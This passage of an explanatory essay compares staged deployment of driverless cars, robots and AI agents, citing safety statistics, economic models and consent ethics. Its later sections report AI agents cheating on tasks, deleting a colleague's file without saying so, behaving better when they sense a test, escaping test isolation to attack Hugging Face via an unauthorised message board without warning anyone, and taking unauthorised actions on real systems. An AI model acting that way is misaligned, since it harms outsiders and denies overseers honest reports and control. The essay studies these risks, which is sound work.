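If autonomous cars are 10% safer than human drivers, an 11% increase in driving would cancel the benefit, but if they are 80% safer, driving would have to increase fivefold. The objection is therefore strong against RAND's lowest threshold but weak against a service with Waymo's record. Waymo's empty miles may not have replaced any human driving, but even if only half of its total miles did, its cars would still have reduced injury crashes by about 64%.

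Geary and Danks suggest that regulators could demand a larger safety gain, or license more cars only as safety improves, for instance another 10,000 cars for each percentage point of improvement. Regulators might also accept more deaths for a time so that blind or elderly people can travel on their own. That would need an open political decision, because some of the people killed would not be those who gained this freedom.

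#### Governments can make roads safer in other ways

Lower speed limits, speed cameras and automatic braking also prevent deaths. In the worked example, measures that halved deaths from human driving would save 15,000 lives over 30 years without any driverless cars. They would also leave fewer deaths for driverless cars to prevent. The RAND model lets users account for this by assuming that ordinary cars become safer over time.

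A country can allow driverless cars and also install speed cameras, and banning the cars would not lead to more cameras. Comparing the two measures matters most when a company cites road deaths as a reason to lower the standard for its own product. If the deaths are an emergency, the government should first use the measures it already knows are effective.

### Economic models of learning about harm

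Economists have studied how fast to adopt a technology whose harms are still unknown. Their advice differs mainly because they disagree about how people discover the harms. Most of this work is about AI in general, but the same question applies to self-driving cars.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose industries can switch to a faster-improving technology. The technology may turn out to cause a disaster, after which some industries cannot switch back. As long as no disaster happens, people become more confident that none will:

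odds of a disaster = starting odds × e^(−λt)

Here t is time in years and λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if the technology is dangerous. In the paper's example, the initial probability is 20% and λ is 0.05, so the probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, confidence that a new technology is safe grows at the same speed whether everyone uses it or nobody does. Early use therefore adds risk without adding knowledge, and the best policy is to adopt slowly. Under that policy, full adoption takes about 40 years in one version of their illustration, and almost 60 if the technology improves faster, because a more powerful technology also does more damage. Firms adopt too quickly when they bear only part of that damage. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, and leave that for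 future work.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that harm comes to light only through use, with the chance of discovery proportional to the scale of use. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, a harmful technology also does damage of 4, and there is a 30% chance that the technology is harmful. The expected loss in the first period is 0.2, but by the second period everyone knows whether the technology is harmful. If society can withdraw a harmful technology, the second period is worth 0.7 on average, or 0.63 after a 10% discount for delay. After subtracting the first-period loss, adopting at once is worth 0.43 overall.

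If society cannot withdraw the technology, the same decision has an expected value of −0.38. Caution is also better if there is a good way to learn about the technology without adopting it. With these numbers, waiting one period is better if laboratory tests would reveal a harmful technology more than about 75% of the time. For driverless cars, the equivalent of laboratory tests is simulation, closed courses and driving with a safety driver, so whether to wait depends on what share of serious faults those methods catch.

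Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, also assume that people learn through use, but in their model each additional user adds less information than the last. That makes a limited test valuable when the harm is very uncertain. They assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and that the regulator can't observe developers' beliefs, so a tax on expected harm won't reliably make developers test enough. Instead, the regulator decides whether to require a test, then uses the results to approve or withdraw the product.

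In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning through use with learning over time, and assume that nobody can scale the technology back down. They propose capping its scale and raising the cap over time at a pace that depends on the evidence. They prove that this policy gives the best worst-case result whatever the firm privately learns. It is also the only such policy that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

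| Model | How people discover harm | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Over time, regardless of use | Adopt slowly |
| Gans | Through use, in proportion to its scale | Adopt quickly if withdrawal is possible and the risk is not too high |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Through use, with each extra user adding less | Test on a few users, then approve or withdraw |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Both over time and through use | Cap growth and adjust the cap to the evidence |

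For driverless cars, the right assumption depends on how rare the hazard is. A fleet that drives 5 million miles has a 99% chance of meeting a hazard that occurs once per million miles, so a small test is enough to find it. For a hazard that occurs once per billion miles, the chance is only 0.5%, and it roughly doubles if the fleet drives twice as far. Gans's assumption is about right for the rarer hazard, the kind a small test will miss.

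A company can withdraw a taxi fleet fairly easily. Waymo took its driverless cars off freeways within days. Withdrawing millions of privately owned cars would be harder, as would restoring bus routes that a city had cut because driverless taxis seemed to make them unnecessary. The economic case for moving quickly is therefore stronger when a company keeps control of its cars. Even then, a cap on growth makes sense while rare hazards remain unknown.

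### Consent and the people outside the car

These calculations add up everyone's gains and losses, but they don't show who has agreed to the risk. Passengers can accept it before getting in, but a company can't ask every cyclist and pedestrian its cars will pass. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) compares public road testing to an experiment on all of them.

In public comments collected in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023), some San Francisco residents call themselves guinea pigs and lab rats. One objects to being an "unwilling participant in their beta testing on our public streets". Others say that a few companies profit while residents bear the risk. People who write to object are not a representative sample of the city, but the validity of their complaint doesn't depend on how many people share it.

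Driverless cars expose pedestrians to risk without their permission, as teenage drivers do. But most people endangered by ordinary traffic also drive or ride in it, so they share the benefit. Someone who never uses a driverless taxi gains only if the cars are safer than human drivers. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) argues that a road user's exposure to risk should reflect how vulnerable they are and whether they chose or consented to the risk. By that standard, a cyclist has a stronger claim to protection than a passenger in the driverless car.

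People outside Waymo's cars seem to have benefited too, since the cars have had far fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists than human drivers would have had. This resolves much of the complaint about unfairness for Waymo on city streets. It doesn't help the road workers whose closed lanes its cars entered, and it isn't evidence about companies that have no record yet.

#### Substitutes for individual consent

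Medical researchers face a similar problem with unconscious emergency patients. *Mutual Benefit* explains that American rules allow research on these patients without presuming their consent, but only under certain conditions. Researchers must consult the community, inform the public beforehand and have independent experts monitor the results, and the patient must stand to benefit directly. A company could meet the first three conditions in a city before launching there, but it would still need evidence that passers-by stand to benefit.

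The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, treats the introduction of any new technology as a social experiment, because some of its effects will come as a surprise. He rejects individual consent as the test. It would give each person a veto, however large the benefit to everyone else, and the information needed for informed consent may not exist yet. He proposes 16 conditions, drawn from the ethics of medical research. Among them are that:

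- there is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks
- those responsible monitor the experiment and can stop it
- they scale it up deliberately, to limit harm and learn more
- a democratically legitimate body approves it
- the people exposed to it can influence it and withdraw from it
- vulnerable people get extra protection or a particular benefit
- risks and benefits are fairly distributed, and those who suffer irreversible harm get compensation

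California's driverless services meet some of these conditions. State agencies approve the services and can stop them, but residents can withdraw only by avoiding the streets where the cars drive. Because the permits don't limit fleet size, the state relies on the company to scale up carefully.

A deployment has to be run as an experiment to count as one. *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* gives two reasons for using the label: an experiment requires close monitoring, and the people running it can stop it. A company that launches without close monitoring exposes the public to the risks of an experiment and gives up most of the knowledge. *Editors' Overview*, an introduction to a set of papers on the subject, describes a further difficulty raised by Kroes, which is that experimenters control the conditions in a laboratory, but this idea of control loses its usual meaning in a system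 made up of people as well as machines. For example, nobody can hold the rest of a city's traffic constant while a company adds a thousand cars.

### The comparison with new drugs

Before selling a drug, a company has to test it on a small number of volunteers, then on larger groups, and show a regulator that the benefits outweigh the risks. It may not sell an untested drug to find out whether it works. Critics of early release ask why a self-driving car, which can kill bystanders, should face a lower standard.

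The comparison with drug approval supports requiring evidence before release, but gives little support for demanding near-perfection. Regulators approve drugs with serious side effects if patients do better with them than without them. A car proven to be 10% safer than human drivers, RAND's lowest threshold, might well pass such a test, but nobody could prove that a car met that threshold.

Cars also differ from drugs in ways that favour earlier release. Engineers can use each mile to improve the software, whereas a pill stays the same however many people take it. A trial large enough to measure deaths would itself be mass deployment. But software changes weaken the evidence from earlier miles, a problem that drug trials don't have. The closest equivalent for cars is staged approval, with injuries as the early measure and closer monitoring as the fleet grows. Geary and Danks likewise compare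 their proposal for gradual licensing to how regulators handle medicines.

### The duty to prevent deaths now

Supporters of faster release reply that people killed by human drivers did not consent either, and that a death a regulator could have prevented matters as much as one caused by a car the regulator approved. Mark Rosekind, then head of the federal road-safety regulator, said in 2016, "We can't stand idly by while we wait for the perfect." The Mercatus Center's *Safety Exemptions and the Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Vehicles* estimates that a 10% delay in deployment would lead to about 34,000 additional deaths over 30 years.

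Medical ethics partly supports this view. Van de Poel includes preventing existing harm under beneficence, the duty to do good. Yet none of his 16 conditions accounts for the people who die while an experiment waits for approval. This is a weakness, because a regulator could satisfy every condition and still delay a life-saving technology for years. The Mercatus figure, however, is based on the assumption that the delayed cars would save lives, and the regulator is still trying to find out whether they would.

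The two positions conflict much less when the evidence shows that the cars already reduce risk for the people around them. Deploying them protects bystanders immediately, and the lives saved by later improvements are a further benefit. The positions conflict most over cars that are still more dangerous than human drivers. In 2016, RAND suggested that releasing such cars might save more lives in the long run if doing so helped developers improve them quickly.

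In the worked example, cars that are 20% more dangerous at first cause 200 additional deaths in the first decade, yet releasing them early saves 2,400 more lives over 30 years than waiting. Someone who cares only about the total would accept this. But the 200 people would die partly so that engineers could learn to protect others, and the Declaration of Helsinki, the main international code for medical research, puts the rights and interests of research subjects ahead of gaining knowledge. The 2,400 lives are also only a forecast, and a backlash could erase the gain. A developer with cars like these should keep safety drivers in them so that it can continue learning without exposing bystanders to more risk than they already face.

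## Robots and software agents: what carries over from driving

Developers of household robots and software agents face the same conflict as developers of driverless cars. They need real use to improve their systems and learn how safe they are, but that use can cause harm. Most methods that work for cars also suit robots, because the physical harm robots do can be counted and developers can limit the conditions in which they operate. The methods are much harder to apply to software agents, which have no unit of use equivalent to the mile driven.

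### Robots in homes and workplaces

Carmakers can record millions of people driving, but people don't normally do housework by controlling a robot, so robot developers have to create their own recordings. Many record people operating robots remotely and train a policy to imitate the recorded movements. Some also sell robots to early customers before the software can do the job alone, and have remote staff handle what it can't.

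1X, a Californian company, chose to start with early customers. In October 2025 it began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid home robot, at $20,000 or $499 a month, with first deliveries planned for 2026. If the robot can't do a chore, the owner can book a session in which an employee operates it remotely and sees through its cameras. The session gets the chore done and gives 1X an example of a task its software couldn't manage. Such examples can be very valuable, as human corrections were in the clothes-folding study.

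A remote operator provides less protection than a safety driver, because the connection can lag or drop and cameras have blind spots. Remote operation also reduces privacy even when nothing goes wrong, because a stranger sees the inside of the home. The owner has agreed to this, but guests and children may not have.

A robot's physical danger depends on its strength and weight. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Unitree H1 humanoid that lost control during testing in July 2025 and damaged equipment. It also cites a lawsuit in which a former safety engineer at Figure AI alleged that the company's humanoids could hit with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. One accident and one allegation are too little evidence to estimate how often robots hurt people, but they suggest that stopping, usually the safest response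 for a car in trouble, may not be enough for a robot that needs power to stay upright.

#### Criteria for release

Yang and colleagues propose that a robot should succeed often enough, act unsafely rarely enough and react fast enough in every safety-critical set of conditions. The team sets the limits for all three before comparing models, and a good result in easy conditions can't make up for a bad one in dangerous conditions. They illustrate this by comparing two models for a warehouse robot, each with 1,000 trials near people.

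| Measure | Model A | Model B | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average task success | 94% | 91% | Set separately for each set of conditions |
| Unsafe actions | 12 | 2 | n/a |
| Upper bound on the unsafe-action rate (95% confidence) | 1.91% | 0.60% | 1% |
| Reaction time that 99% of responses meet | 180 ms | 60 ms | 100 ms |

Model A performs the task better but fails the safety and speed requirements. Model B meets both requirements, but the team still has to check that it succeeds often enough in each set of conditions.

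The same limit applies after release. In another of the paper's examples, a robot took 4 unsafe actions in 1,500 trials before release, which gives an upper bound of 0.61% on its true rate of unsafe actions. A later check found 10 in 2,000 trials, which raises the bound to 0.85%. The robot still passes, but by a smaller margin. The increase may be chance, because even if the true rate had stayed the same, at least 10 of the 14 unsafe actions would fall in the later period about one time in five.

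A limit of 1% is lenient unless most unsafe actions are harmless. If a robot did 20 tasks a day in those conditions, a rate of 0.61% would mean an unsafe action about every eight days. Showing that the robot injures someone less than once per million tasks would take about 3 million tasks without an injury, which 1,000 robots could complete in five months at that pace. But the maker has no human injury rate to base that target on, because nobody records how many injuries people cause per chore, such as a load of laundry.

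Human takeovers cause the same difficulty for robots as for cars. Suppose a robot completes 500 trials with no known unsafe action, but people intervene in 12 of them. Yang and colleagues would report that between 0% and 2.4% of the trials would have ended badly without help. If all 12 count as unsafe, the upper bound on the true rate is 3.9%. Reporting the range is more honest than counting the interventions as successes, and it doesn't require guessing what the robot would have done.

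A robot's record can also lose value without any change to its software. In the paper's example, a mobile robot needs to stay at least 1.90 metres from a person. That distance rises to 2.86 metres if its brakes weaken, its reactions slow by 60 milliseconds and its sensor readings become less certain. A robot that still keeps to the old distance is then too close.

### The case for releasing AI models in steps

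AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic also release new systems gradually and learn from their use. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. The main argument for it is that testers cannot foresee everything millions of people will do with a model, so some faults and forms of misuse will appear only after release. Gradual release also makes each surprise smaller and gives schools, employers and governments time to adapt before models become more powerful.

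Deploying a model does reveal attempts to misuse it. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company has seen and blocked potential attempts to use its models for bioweapons. He also argues that a company has far more influence on the industry's safety practices if its models are among the most advanced. This second argument is a weaker reason to release a particular model, because any competing company could use it to justify almost any release.

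The benefits of gradual deployment depend on each step being small. A city launch adds a known number of cars, but a laboratory may not know how much more capable a new model is until people have used it for a while. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that models' abilities and behaviour can change suddenly as the models grow. A company also can't recall a model that people have downloaded, though it can switch off one that runs on its own computers.

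Checks at public release may also come too late to be the main safeguard. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm less likely from outside use of its models than from use inside the company, where agents work on research before the public has access. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, therefore thinks regular assessments of a whole company are much more promising than assessing a single model at launch. METR tried this in early 2026 with agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (*Frontier Risk Report*, 2026).

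### No equivalent of the mile

A software agent's measured rate of harm depends heavily on the unit of exposure. Suppose two agents each take one harmful action per 10,000 steps, but one does tasks of 50 steps and the other tasks of 500. They are equally safe per step, but the first causes harm in 0.5% of its tasks and the second in 4.9%.

There is no human benchmark to settle which unit is right. Police and insurers keep records of crashes, but no one counts how many times per thousand tasks office workers delete a colleague's files or falsify a result. Agents' tasks also change much faster than roads do, so a good record from a year of short coding jobs is weak evidence about an agent that now works unsupervised for days.

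Many people who use AI models try to make them cause harm, which pedestrians rarely do with cars. Gray Swan (2025), an AI security company, ran a public contest with the UK AI Security Institute in which people made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times, or 3.4%. In a contest in November 2026, attacks on the most resistant model succeeded 0.3% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who could make 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Attackers can also share methods that work, so a measured failure rate may not hold for long.

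Copies of one model can fail together, as cars with the same software can. But a company can start thousands of copies in minutes, and those copies can exchange messages. The staged expansion described earlier is also hard to apply, because laboratories replace their models every few months.

A model may also behave better in a test because it picks up clues that it is being tested. By the zero-event rule, 3,000 clean runs would show with 95% confidence that an agent misbehaves less than once per 1,000 tasks. But if the agent behaves differently in real use, even 3 million clean tests wouldn't establish that rate for real use. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may detect tests more often than it believes. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the published tests (Cotra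 (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*).

### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan published a comparison of agents from several developers in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit for a task without doing it properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and that each variant runs five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

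| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report on the results. With so few scenarios, the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% could easily be luck, but the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be luck and can help a company choose between those two models.

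These percentages measure how often models cheat in scenarios that deliberately offer an opportunity to do so. Estimating how often they cheat in ordinary use also requires knowing how often real tasks offer a similar opportunity, just as estimating a crash rate from simulated cut-ins requires knowing how often drivers cut in. For example, a model with a 0.8% rate would cheat about once per 12,500 tasks if one task in 100 offered such an opportunity. A model with a 62.8% rate would cheat slightly less often, about once per 16,000 tasks, if only one task in 10,000 did. Nobody has published reliable figures for how common these opportunities are in real tasks.

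The measured rate of cheating also depends on how carefully someone looks for it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Before being told not to cheat, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but only 26.1% honestly, so they cheated on at least 15% of attempts. NIST, the American standards agency, had earlier found cheating in 0.3% of its logs for the same exercises. The studies covered different models, which may explain part of the gap, but NIST warns that its figures show what its tool detected and aren't an absolute claim about any model. UK AISI, the British institute that co-ran the 2025 contest, likewise treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

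Instructions also change how often models cheat. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest warning reduced a measure of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but it made four of the models cheat more. A company that words its instructions differently from the testers may therefore get a different rate from the same model.

Cheating on a minor task may be a sign of problems on serious ones. Cawley (2026) quotes this argument in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, and InternetUA cites an Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. This is a good reason to investigate a high score, but an analyst can't use it to predict the number of serious incidents, just as they can't calculate a death rate from a count of hard braking.

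### When testing harms outsiders

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could hack, using computers it believed were isolated. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to find out how the test would score them. According to *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explanatory website, METR found no evidence that any of them tried to warn a human.

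The incident shows that a test can harm people who have nothing to do with it. Unlike a prototype car on a closed course, a capable agent may be able to open its test environment to other agents, so its developer has to count testing as exposing outsiders to risk.

In another test, UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and some safeguards switched off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI has since stopped allowing internet access by default in such tests.

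In four other cases, an outside partner's configuration mistake connected Claude models to the internet during tests, and they gained access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but had overlooked a set of transcripts containing the fourth. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. This wider search makes a large undetected incident less likely, although it relied partly on a Claude model to judge what mattered.

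In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security, but also its models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. OpenAI said in August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

Better isolation is the obvious remedy, but it makes the test less realistic. If an agent has no internet access, colleagues or real accounts, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. A tester can partly make up for this by adding real access one service at a time, with someone watching who can cut the connection. This safeguard depends on that person actually watching, and in Uber's Tempe crash the safety driver was not watching the road.

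### How laboratories decide a model is good enough

Anthropic explains its reasoning in risk reports, which work much like safety cases. The August 2026 report, covering February to July, addresses misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. It rates the overall risk as "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the previous rating was "very low", and that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its filters that it had not noticed at the time. These ratings are judgements that no test result would clearly prove wrong.

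Laboratories also use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. They make sense because a laboratory can test whether a model can do something dangerous before it does it. But the tests can stop being informative. ai.rud.is reports that models now do so well on Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research that the tests no longer distinguish between them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A threshold is of little use as an early warning if experts are still debating months later whether models have crossed it.

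A laboratory can restrict early access to selected customers or outside testers. This limits the damage from ordinary faults and gives the laboratory time to fix them. It reveals less about misuse, because trusted partners are the people least likely to attempt it. Outside testers may also have very little time. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release. It used five tasks to examine whether the model could speed up AI research, and did not assess the model's alignment.

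#### METR's review of October 2026

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is one of the most detailed outside assessments of a laboratory's safety argument. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

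This reason for confidence weakens as models improve. If a shuttle is safe because it can't exceed 10 mph, that is little evidence that the same software would be safe at 60. If METR is right, Anthropic's next report can't rely on the low rating in this one and will need much stronger evidence about monitoring and alignment.

The review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and METR kept its conclusions. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

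#### How independent the assessors are

Anthropic has since given a METR team access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic, 2026). This should help, because a company that writes its own report also chooses what the assessor sees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) replies that METR has too few staff, close social ties to the laboratories and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The lack of authority is the hardest objection to answer, because METR can only publish its disagreement, whereas California can take Waymo's cars off the freeway. Still, METR's criticisms have embarrassed Anthropic despite those social ties.

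METR could freely share the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but readers can't check them because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Cotra argues that the field isn't ready for routine audits, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI, and that researchers can't develop safety standards from private judgements. By contrast, Waymo's critics can at least recalculate its injury rate from published miles and crashes. Laboratories could start by publishing how many tasks their agents complete, how many incidents the laboratories find and how they searched for them.
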